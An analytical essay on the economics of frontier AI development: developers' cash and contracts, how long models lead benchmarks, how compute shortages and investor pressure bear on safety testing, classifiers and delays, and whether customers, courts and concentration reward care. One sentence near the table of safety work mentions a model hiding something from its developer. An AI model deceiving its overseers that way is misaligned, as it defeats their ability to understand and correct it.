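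Anthropic's $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments would cover the year's payments almost twice over, even with no revenue. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had all but about $9 billion of it. The November listing and a private placement raised another $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal, though some of that went to fees and existing shareholders.

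A delay that cost $1 billion would use less than 1% of the September reserve, so fear of running out of cash is a poor explanation for any haste at Anthropic in 2026 or 2027. It could become a better explanation later, because the reserve and the new money together cover only about half of the $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030.

OpenAI looks more exposed. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that it had missed its own targets for revenue and new users. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the report, Friar had told colleagues that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow faster. Board members had also begun to question Altman's drive for more computing power. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Says Company Hits Core Targets Despite Stretch Goals* recounts that OpenAI called the report "prime clickbait", and that Friar said companies always set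 internal targets above their public ones. The original report relies on unnamed sources, but the concern is plausible for a company that lost more than $1.7 billion a month in 2025.

### How long a model leads

Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 tests into a single measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models led it from the end of that period to June 2026, none for as long as 100 days. Their median lead was about seven weeks.

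A model can lose its lead to a rival or to its maker's next release. The scores and release dates that Epoch AI lists give this sequence for the last year of the data:

| Model | Company | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
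| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | Still leading in June |

OpenAI lost the lead to another company only once that year, for 23 days. Many of the shorter leads ended because OpenAI replaced its own model, although The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* cites them as a sign that competition has become much fiercer. Some of the score differences were also tiny. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

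Still, OpenAI's rivals were close behind even when it led. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, and it scored only 0.3 points lower. Claude Fable 5 came equally close to GPT-5.5 Pro in June. OpenAI might have released new models less often if it had faced weaker competition.

A company can also lead the market without leading the index. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, when OpenAI's models had the highest scores. A model can earn well as long as it is among the best for its customers' work, so its commercial life is probably longer than seven weeks. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for four months, but Sevilla and colleagues found that even this was too short to earn back its development cost.

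### One pool of chips

When a company uses a chip for a safety experiment, it gives up the money it could have earned by using the chip to serve customers. This opportunity cost can be much higher than the chip's rent.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $6.80 of revenue for every dollar of computing it used to serve paying customers. If a safety experiment took $10 million of that computing and the company replaced none of it, the company would lose about $68 million in sales. That is close to an upper limit, because a company would normally take chips from less valuable work first and can sometimes rent more at short notice. If short-term capacity costs twice as much as contracted capacity, renting replacement chips would bring the cost of the experiment down to $20 million.

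Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* reports Friar's claim that OpenAI's revenue grows in proportion to its computing capacity, with both roughly tripling in 2025. This doesn't prove that extra chips bring in extra revenue, because a company with more customers also buys more chips. But a finance chief who believes they do has a reason to see any chip not used for growth as lost income. Anthropic expects the shortage to continue. It told investors in a draft prospectus that the use of advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

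A shortage makes chips more expensive for every purpose, including research on more capable models. Managers would cut safety work more than other work only if they undervalued it. They may well undervalue it when the benefits go mostly to people outside the company, or when the work succeeds by preventing something that might never have happened.

### Investors who pay for growth

PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40 to 50% to justify the $965 billion valuation it received in May 2026. That revenue would be five to seven times the company's third-quarter rate. If the margin fell below 35%, PitchBook's estimate of fair value would drop by 70 to 81%.

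When a company's value depends heavily on future growth, investors may react to a delay more strongly than its direct cost warrants. At its offer price in November, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or 16 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. A delay that costs $1 billion once should lower the company's value by about $1 billion. If investors take the delay as a sign that annual revenue will be $1 billion lower for good, the company's value would fall by $16 billion at the same multiple.

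Prediction markets provide some evidence of how investors react to slower growth. After news of Anthropic's third quarter, they lowered their estimate of the company's value by about 4%, according to thezvi, who thinks the fall was small because traders already knew that Anthropic's models had fallen behind. Even so, 4% of a company worth $1 trillion is $40 billion. The slowdown was not caused by a safety delay, though, and investors might be more forgiving of a delay the company explained in advance.

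Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicts that public shareholders will demand rising earnings and wider margins. Bill Gunderson, a fund manager quoted in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), said Anthropic has "got to get to profitability soon". But outside shareholders can't force the company to launch sooner. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes through a special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its public mission, elects four of the seven directors.

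Unhappy shareholders can still sell. A lower share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by issuing stock, and it reduces the value of shares held by staff, including those who decide when a model is ready. Lenders also have some influence. Amodei has said he hopes to borrow more once Anthropic's debt is rated investment grade, and thezvi puts the rating one notch below that. These pressures are probably mild for a company that has just raised more than $100 billion, but they matter much more to a developer that needs new money within months.

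### The sunk-cost objection

The standard objection to much of this is that sunk costs and unavoidable payments shouldn't affect the choice of launch date. If a launch today would bring in $6 billion and a launch next month $5 billion, waiting costs the developer $1 billion, whatever the size of its bill. With a $70 billion bill, it would lose $64 billion by launching today or $65 billion by waiting. With a $7 billion bill, it would lose $1 billion or $2 billion.

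In 1985, the psychologists Arkes and Blumer studied people's tendency to continue a project because of what they have already spent on it. They quote an advocate of nuclear power who expected that nobody in their right mind would stop the builders once they had put a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground. Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, however compelling it may seem.

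In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that reacting to past spending is often rational. Past spending can carry information, affect reputations, or leave a company short of money or time. Shortage of money is the simplest of these to apply to AI. For example, a developer that has $10 billion in the bank, takes in $5 billion a month and owes its suppliers $6 billion a month can wait ten months for a new model to close the gap. If it owes $7 billion a month, it can wait only five. The payments are unavoidable in both cases, but their size limits how long the company can test the model.

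Long before the money runs out, lenders and investors may charge more or refuse to lend, which can bring that limit forward. For example, the interest on the notes that Anthropic may issue to Broadcom rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets.

Managers may also launch early to defend their own past decisions. An executive who persuaded the board to spend $5 billion on a model looks better when the model is on sale than when it is still in testing. Launching early can then make sense for the executive even when it is bad for the company. It is hard to know how often this happens at AI developers. Gwern argues in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* that convincing examples of sunk-cost bias usually involve organisations and probably have other causes, such as competition. A developer that seems to rush out a model because of what it cost may instead be worried about a rival.

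### What a month's delay costs

A hypothetical example separates the effect of rivalry from the effect of cost. Suppose a new model earns $1 billion a month more than its predecessor, after the cost of serving it, until a rival matches it six months from now. Launching today earns the developer an extra $6 billion, and waiting a month reduces that to $5 billion if the rival doesn't also wait.

If the rival also waits a month, the developer still gets its six months but receives the $6 billion a month later. At an interest rate of 3% a year, that delay costs about $15 million, while waiting alone costs almost 70 times as much.

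| Time until a rival matches the model | Extra income from launching today | Loss from waiting a month alone | Loss if the rival waits too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | $2 billion | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Six months | $6 billion | $1 billion | $15 million |
| Twelve months | $12 billion | $1 billion | $30 million |

A developer that waits alone loses $1 billion, whether it spent $100 million or $5 billion training the model. If its rivals waited too, the delay would cost only $65 million, even at the 13% interest on Anthropic's notes, so rivalry accounts for nearly all of the loss. The loss is more serious when the lead is short, because a month's delay uses up half of a two-month lead but only a twelfth of a one-year lead.

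Training costs matter indirectly. If the model cost $5 billion to develop, the $6 billion leaves a profit of $1 billion, and a one-month delay is enough to wipe that out. A developer that relies on each model to pay for the next can't often afford such a delay.

The example assumes that the rival will catch up on a fixed date, which is reasonable for a competitor with its own research programme. A competitor that learns by copying may need to see the model first, so a later launch would also delay the copy. The developer would then keep its six months and lose only about $15 million, even if it waited alone. Most rivals are probably between these two cases. But customers who switch during the delay may not return when the new model arrives, and the loss could then exceed $1 billion.

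Six months is a long lead over another American developer, but about typical for a lead over Chinese ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If the leading American companies all waited a month, they would give up a small part of that lead, but if they waited half a year they might lose most of it. The disadvantage of waiting together therefore grows steeply once a pause is long enough for outsiders to catch up.

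### Which safety costs the pressure falls on

The pressure doesn't fall equally on tests before release, checks on every request, research and delay.

A developer pays for pre-release tests once per model, however many people use it, so the expense is small beside billions in sales, but it adds up with frequent releases. OpenAI released five models that reached the top of the index between October 2025 and April 2026, about 50 days apart on average. Four weeks of testing per model would take up more than half of the average gap between releases. Testers can work on one model while researchers develop the next, but only if the developer has enough staff and chips for both.

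The cost of checking every request is the easiest of these to measure, because Anthropic has published figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version added 23.7% to compute costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on its replacement, treats that overhead as an obstacle to using the first version widely. One redesign blocked more attacks but needed 50% more computing. The final version screens all traffic with a probe that needs very little computing, because it reuses calculations the model has already made, and sends only suspicious exchanges to more powerful classifiers. It adds about 1% to compute costs on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

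Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of serving some models, which falls between the two figures. Differences between models may explain the gap, since the same classifier adds a larger percentage to the cost of serving a cheap model than an expensive one.

Anthropic's serving costs ($2.38 billion) and revenue ($16.29 billion) for the first half of 2026 give a sense of what these percentages mean. If those figures included no classifiers, adding them to every request would have had roughly these effects:

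| Cost of the classifiers | Extra computing, if chips are available | Lost sales, if every chip is busy |
|---|---|---|
| 23.7% on top of serving costs | $560 million | $3.1 billion |
| 5% of the total serving cost | $130 million | $810 million |
| 1% on top of serving costs | $24 million | $160 million |

The last column is much larger because a company with no spare chips has to turn customers away. When each request takes 23.7% more computing, the same chips can handle 19% fewer requests. The chip shortage therefore makes safeguards more expensive. The table leaves out customers annoyed by a refusal. The first version of the classifiers raised the share of harmless requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, while the new version refuses about 0.05% of them.

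Amodei worries that rivals could save money by removing their classifiers, which would put pressure on everyone else to do the same. The temptation would be strong at an overhead of 23.7%, but it is slight at 1%, because a developer that dropped the safeguard would risk a scandal to save very little money. In this case, the pressure to cut costs led Anthropic to make a safeguard cheaper instead of abandoning it. However, the overhead figures are Anthropic's own measurements, and other safeguards may be harder to make so efficient.

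Safety research is more vulnerable to the shortage of chips. A developer can postpone a safety experiment without missing a launch or breaking a contract, and nobody outside the company will notice. The effect appears later, when researchers understand a more capable model less well than they would have. No leading developer publishes how much of its computing goes to such research, so outsiders cannot check whether the share falls when chips run short.

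But the cost structure creates the most pressure against delay. In the example, a month's wait alone costs $1 billion, more than six times what a 1% classifier would have cost Anthropic over half a year even with every chip busy. The developer could sensibly spend up to about $33 million on extra staff or chips for each day they took off its tests. The pressure can therefore increase spending on safety work that money speeds up, such as automated testing. But it discourages work that needs time whatever the budget, such as letting outside experts examine a model for weeks, or finding out why it misbehaves before training a more powerful one.

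## The case that customers, liability and reputation reward safety

In the last example, waiting a month cost the developer $1 billion. But a developer that releases an unsafe model may lose customers, pay damages and provoke stricter rules. If it expects those losses to exceed what it gains by releasing sooner, it has a commercial reason to be careful even in a close race.

Amodei has argued for years that safety helps to sell models. He told Fortune (2023) that many of Anthropic's early customers were businesses that cared a lot about models behaving predictably and not making up facts. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) reports that by late 2025 he was describing "synergies" between safety research and the models that businesses want. Businesses want a model to follow instructions and want to know why it gave a particular answer, and safety researchers study both problems.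 Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei also argues that models have to be easy to control and understand for the world to avoid disaster.

He thinks a company's business model matters too. A company that makes its money from advertising needs its users' attention, which gives it a reason to make its products addictive. A company that sells to businesses does better when its models work reliably. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so it benefits if people accept this argument.

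### What each incentive depends on

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, examined the incentives more sceptically. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They thought AI companies had the same reasons to make safe products as other companies, but weaker ones:

| Incentive | How it rewards safety | What it depends on | Why it may be weak for AI |
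|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | They avoid unsafe products or pay less for them | Seller and buyer both know how safe the product is | Even developers struggle to predict how a model will fail |
| Reputation | An accident costs the company future business | The company expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years | A sudden technical lead could be worth more than a good name |
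| Liability | Victims sue for damages | Courts can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay | The harm may be too widely spread to trace, or too large to pay for |
| Regulation | Penalties make carelessness expensive | Regulators understand the technology | Companies can move abroad, and rules may come too late |

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, industry standards, lawsuits and customers together make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures, so none of these incentives has to be strong enough on its own.

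### How a careful company could pull its rivals up

Supporters of this position hope for a "race to the top", in which one company's high standard forces others to match it. Askell and colleagues describe the choice between careful and fast development as a game between two companies. Suppose a company's annual profits, in invented numbers, are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
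| Company is careful | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| Company is fast | $12 billion | $7 billion |

Each company does better by being fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore end up with $7 billion, although both could have had $10 billion.

Now suppose customers pay more for careful work. If this adds $0.5 billion to a careful company's profit, both companies still choose speed. If it adds $2.5 billion, both choose care. If it adds $1.5 billion, a company earns more by being careful when its rival is fast ($7.5 billion against $7 billion), but more by being fast when its rival is careful ($12 billion against $11.5 billion), so the market ends up with one careful company and one fast one. Care can therefore be profitable for one company without leading its rival to be careful too. If a fast company instead expected to pay the same amount in damages, the choices would be the same.

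A careful company can change a rival's behaviour only by making caution cheaper or carelessness more expensive for everyone. Anthropic may have made caution cheaper when it greatly reduced the cost of running its classifiers and published the method. Publishing a method can also affect a rival's liability. American courts often judge negligence by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented, so a rival would find it harder to defend leaving out a cheap, well-known safeguard.

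Voluntary standards have worked better in some industries than in others. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. Askell and colleagues note that experts generally rate it above Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. One possible reason is that the US nuclear regulator can monitor the institute's scheme and punish companies that fall short.

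### Which customers ask for safety

Customers differ widely in how much safety they want and in what they mean by it. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares the use of AI by businesses, consumers, governments and the developers themselves.

Established businesses are cautious buyers. A power company could face lawsuits and public anger if an AI model disrupted its service, and its security staff will watch what the model does. CNAS thinks this caution could lead AI developers to compete on safety if businesses become their most profitable customers, as many in the industry expect. But caution can also lead a business to buy less AI. In the Census Bureau surveys that CNAS cites, only 18% of American businesses were using it.

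Businesses also find it hard to tell which model is safer. Developers publish a "model card" with each release, describing the model's abilities and test results, but the cards follow no common format and mainly address other AI specialists. A company choosing between two products can't easily use the cards to compare the risks for its own work. Askell and colleagues identified this information problem in 2019.

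Consumers put less pressure on developers. They may worry about their own data being stolen, but much less about whether their chatbot makes cyberattacks on others easier. OpenAI expects businesses to provide only about 40% of its revenue by 2030.

Governments have stronger reasons than any other customer to want safe AI, because they would bear more of the harm from a catastrophe. They could write safety requirements into their contracts, and those requirements could become industry standards. But governments may also ask developers to remove safeguards, especially for military or police work. CNAS cites a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in spring 2026 as an example. Anthropic's emphasis on safety had already lost it goodwill in Washington, where Kahn found senior officials ranging from sceptical to hostile.

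When a developer uses a model only inside the company, no customer can demand that it be safe. CNAS warns that developers may then see less need for safeguards, because they assume the public will never have access to it. This is a large gap in the argument, since most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to training, research and internal use.

### What buyers say and what they pay for

The best evidence that safety wins sales comes from Salesforce, a business software company. An executive there told Kahn that customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed the company to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. This is better evidence than a survey in which buyers say safety matters, because these customers acted on their concern.

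But Kahn also found that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did their work better. The design company Figma chose it for the code it writes. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to it for spreadsheets and presentations. The drug company Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 10 to 15 minutes. None of the three companies gave protection against catastrophic misuse as the reason.

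Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "safety". Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. She was describing reliability, which a customer can check within days. Safety can also mean that the model won't help a stranger make a weapon, which most customers never test.

Price also works against safety. Most businesses in 2025 were willing to pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks, but an IBM executive said his company would probably have missed its target price for a coding product if it had used only Claude. Many software developers choose cheaper open-weight models, although anyone with enough technical skill can remove their safeguards.

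Some companies run models on their own machines because they want more control. CNAS expects large businesses to do this to protect sensitive data, even if they have to give up the most advanced models. This is a safety measure for the buyer, but it may make everyone else less safe, because a model that a bank can download is also available to criminals.

No public figures show how many sales a developer has won or lost because of its safety record alone. A good test would compare two models with the same price and ability but different safety records, but the market rarely offers such a pair. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a February 2026 interview in which Amodei admitted that his company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure. His account suggests that the reward for safety is incomplete, since safety and commercial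 pressure would conflict little if customers paid for safety in full.

### What courts and insurers can add

Courts can make a developer pay for harm to people who never bought its product. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors over its use of pirated books. Kahn writes that a defeat in court might have bankrupted Anthropic. The case suited the legal system because the authors could identify their books and the company that had copied them. It is much harder to prove that a particular model made an attack possible, or that the attacker couldn't have found the same help elsewhere.

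Several lawsuits concern people who killed themselves or others after long conversations with chatbots. These cases will help to settle how far developers are responsible for what their models write. Social media companies have relied on Section 230 of a 1996 law, which protects websites from responsibility for what their users post. Recent legal scholarship cited by CNAS suggests that this protection probably doesn't cover AI models, because they produce the text themselves. Until courts decide, developers can only guess how much they would have to pay in damages if they were careless.

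Insurance could reward safety before anyone gets hurt, because an insurer that can tell which companies are careful will charge them less. But some major insurers have started to exclude AI from their general liability policies because they can't work out how large the risk is. A business that uses AI then has to bear the loss itself, which may make it choose its supplier more carefully or buy no AI at all. A few insurers sell special AI policies, but CNAS describes that market as underdeveloped.

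Even perfect courts and insurers couldn't make a company pay more than it has. A precaution that removes a 1% chance of a catastrophe causing $5 trillion of damage is worth $50 billion to the world. A developer worth $1.1 trillion, as Anthropic was at its November share price, can lose no more than that, so the precaution is worth at most $11 billion to its shareholders. It is worth at most $100 million to the shareholders of a developer worth $10 billion. If the damage doubled to $10 trillion, neither company would have any more reason to act. Askell and colleagues expected companies to give too little weight to extreme risks for this reason.

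### What happened at airlines

Airlines offer a good test of whether financial pressure affects safety, because accidents are hard to hide. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accidents of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year. She counted accidents that caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft, and allowed for differences such as flight length and the share of flights that were international.

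An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. Accident rates were falling by roughly 7% a year anyway, so this large difference in margin mattered only about as much as one year of general progress. In Rose's main analysis, the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is stronger when she compares each airline with its own record in other years, so good management alone is unlikely to explain both the profits and the safety.

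The link was clearest at the smaller airlines in the sample, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest. She suggests this may be because large airlines can raise money more easily or face closer supervision. Anthropic can also raise money easily, but no regulator supervises AI developers as closely as the Federal Aviation Administration supervises airlines.

A later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. This may be because managers close to a target are the most tempted to save money, though Madsen, who carried out the analysis, doesn't think they consciously choose to cut safety. If AI developers behave in the same way,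 a company slightly short of its investors' expectations may be more dangerous than one far short of them.

Rose's data also cover a sudden increase in competition. The US government stopped controlling air fares and routes in 1978, and new airlines entered the market. Accident rates did not rise afterwards. Rose's earlier paper, *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (1987), found weak evidence that they fell faster than before. This supports the view that competition need not erode safety, but federal safety rules remained in force throughout. Airlines also differ from AI developers in that their own customers are usually among the victims of an accident and small accidents are common enough for everyone to learn from.

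### What happened at banks and at Boeing

A bank's charter is its licence to operate. The more profit a bank expects from staying in business, the more its charter is worth and the more it loses if it fails. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tested whether stronger competition had reduced the value of charters and so led banks to make riskier investments and hold less capital against losses. The working paper of the same title used data on 85 large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that banks took more risk as their charters lost value.

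Later studies disagreed about how competition affects bank risk. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2023) isolated changes in competition that the banks had not caused. It found that more competition "materially boosts bank risk" and lowers profits and charter values. By contrast, *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* describes a model in which thin profits bring banks closer to failure, so they choose safer loans. The banks in the model still fail more often, because low margins leave them less able to absorb losses.

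If AI developers resemble banks, a developer with future profits to protect has more reason to be careful than one that competition has left with little to lose. The comparison is imperfect because deposit insurance gives a bank's customers little reason to check how it invests, whereas AI customers have no such guarantee. But the public would bear any damage that a developer couldn't afford to pay for, much as a government insurer bears the losses of a failed bank. Another difference is that researchers can measure a bank's risk of default from its accounts and share price, but a developer's accounts don't show how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe.

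Boeing's 737 MAX suggests that the fear of losses is not always enough to make a company put safety first. The US House transport committee concluded in its final report of September 2020 that competition from Airbus's A320neo had put Boeing under great financial pressure to cut costs and keep the new plane on schedule. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of extra simulator training for pilots. A faulty reading from a single sensor could cause a new control system to push the plane's nose down. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people and led authorities around the world to ground the plane.

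Boeing depended on its reputation, sold to expert customers and needed a regulator's approval for every design, yet it still underestimated the danger while a rival was taking its customers. An AI developer usually has less outside supervision. It can correct a faulty model within hours, whereas Boeing's planes were grounded for well over a year, but a fast correction doesn't help if the first serious failure does irreversible damage.

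### How far the overlap between safety and sales reaches

The usual reply to these doubts is that much safety work serves customers and the public at once. This is true of some work and much less true of the rest:

| Safety work | Who benefits most | How much customers reward it |
|---|---|---|
| Making a model follow instructions and stop inventing facts | The customer | A lot, because failures are easy to notice |
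| Stopping a model from revealing a company's secrets | The customer | A fair amount, especially after a leak |
| Refusing to help with biological weapons | Outsiders | Little, unless there is a scandal |
| Protecting a model's parameters from theft | The developer and outsiders | Little |
| Controlling models that only the developer uses | The developer and outsiders | Not directly |

What researchers learn from making products reliable can help with other safety research. A method for finding out why a model misread a contract might also reveal that a model is hiding something from its developer. Income from reliable products can also pay for research that no customer asked for.

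But customers stop paying for more reliability once a model is reliable enough for them. Suppose a model fails badly once in every million requests. A business that sends 10,000 requests a month would wait about eight years, on average, to see such a failure, and would reasonably consider the model excellent. A developer whose model answers a billion requests a day would cause a thousand of these failures daily. Making them ten times rarer could matter a great deal to the public, but few customers would notice.

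The two aims can also conflict. A model that carries out instructions more reliably is more useful to both honest businesses and criminals. Preventing criminal use means refusing some requests, and every such safeguard risks turning away a few honest customers by mistake.

In an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), Amodei said he had always advocated "responsible and thoughtful regulation", and he doesn't claim that the market can do all of this alone. CNAS wants the law to require developers to tell the government about certain severe risks, particularly those from models they use only internally, where no customer can ask about them.

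## The case that high costs restrain the race by limiting competitors

The expense of frontier AI might slow the race by keeping most companies out of it. A leader with few rivals has less reason to hurry. If the few companies in the race earn good profits, they also have more to lose from a disaster, as banks with valuable charters did in Keeley's data. And a regulator can watch five companies more closely than fifty. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, suggest that developers in a concentrated market may take more account of accidents and misuse, because competition can push companies to release products sooner and do less safety research.

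### How many companies a market can support

Suppose AI customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and a company has to spend $15 billion a year on development to stay at the frontier. If the companies share the market equally, their profits are:

| Companies | Margin for each | Profit for each after development |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 billion | $45 billion |
| 2 | $30 billion | $15 billion |
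| 3 | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| 4 | $15 billion | $0 |
| 5 | $12 billion | −$3 billion |

The market supports at most four companies, because with a fifth, all of them would lose money. The $15 billion figure is plausible, since Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $12 billion a year.

The table also shows a weakness in the argument. With two companies in the market, each would have $15 billion of yearly profit to protect, but with four, none would make a profit. If newcomers keep entering as long as they can break even, competition will eliminate the profits that were supposed to make everyone careful.

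High fixed costs also increase the reward for outlasting a rival. When three companies become two, each survivor's profit triples, and the last company left earns $45 billion a year. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues that developers already expect the makers of the best models to capture most of the market, and that this expectation favours rapid progress over careful safety work.

Tougher price competition would shrink the $60 billion. In the extreme case, called Bertrand competition, companies with near-identical products undercut each other until the price just covers marginal cost. That leaves nothing to pay for development, so the market can't support even two companies for long. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, thought the leading developers were close to this point in November 2024. Anthropic, at least, has since moved well away from it, with a serving margin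 of 85% in 2026.

A larger market doesn't necessarily make room for more companies. If the margin doubles to $120 billion and rivalry pushes each company's development budget to $30 billion, the market still has room for at most four. The extra spending keeps newcomers out, but it also speeds up development.

### Whether the barrier has held

In September 2023, Vipra and Korinek saw OpenAI as well ahead with GPT-4. They expected the frontier to tend towards natural monopoly, where one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where users choose the better of two answers. xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

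However, the original GPT-4 was about 20 months old by then. By the leaderboard's formula, users would have preferred OpenAI's latest model over the original GPT-4 about 71% of the time, but over Google's best model only 55% of the time. Many companies had reached the 2023 frontier, but far fewer had reached the 2024 frontier.

xAI's later history also suggests that staying at the frontier is harder than reaching it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 the company had less than half of OpenAI's computing power. A few months later it agreed to rent its entire first large data centre to Anthropic.

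Epoch AI sees signs that the industry is consolidating around OpenAI and Anthropic. Together they probably used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, a share of 20% would grow to about 80% in five years. Epoch AI calls this calculation naive, but if their share grew anything like that much, newcomers would struggle to find chips even if they had the money.

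### Why following costs less than leading

A company behind the frontier can skip experiments whose results it already knows. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so a follower that knew every result in advance could in theory have saved the other nine tenths. Real followers save much less, since MiniMax and Z.ai also spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs.

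Even so, by Denain and Wu's figures, neither spent a twentieth as much on R&D compute in a year as OpenAI. In April 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, almost exactly what GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier, according to Epoch AI. Z.ai had probably increased its spending by then, so this comparison is only a rough guide to the cost of following the frontier.

Ideas spread when researchers publish papers, change jobs or talk to friends at other companies. Once rivals know that something can be done, they also know where to concentrate their efforts. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But Epoch AI points out that leading companies learn from followers too,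 especially from those that publish their models.

Followers can also train on a leader's outputs through distillation. DeepSeek showed how much this can transfer when it used answers from its R1 model to train smaller models:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Score on MATH | Score on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
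| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller models kept most of R1's skill at mathematics but lost much of its ability to answer science questions. The smallest scored little higher on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing.

Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough for R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that the technique cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. That wouldn't close the gap, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* also argues that copying alone is unlikely to explain how close Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came to the best American models in July 2026, and that Moonshot's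 own talent and resources must have mattered too.

Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, lagged the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags on some tasks, with six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the average lag may be seven or eight months. But private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that don't always serve them at full quality.

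### Catching up and leading

American companies have developed every model that has topped the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023. Copying can bring a follower close to the leader, but overtaking it takes better ideas or more compute. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect companies with little compute to find new ideas faster, because testing ideas takes compute and the richest companies can also pay the most for researchers.

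This gives the leaders some control over the pace. If they all slowed down, a company that relied on copying them would soon run out of things to copy, but one with a strong research programme of its own would keep going. Judging by Kimi K3, Moonshot may be such a company.

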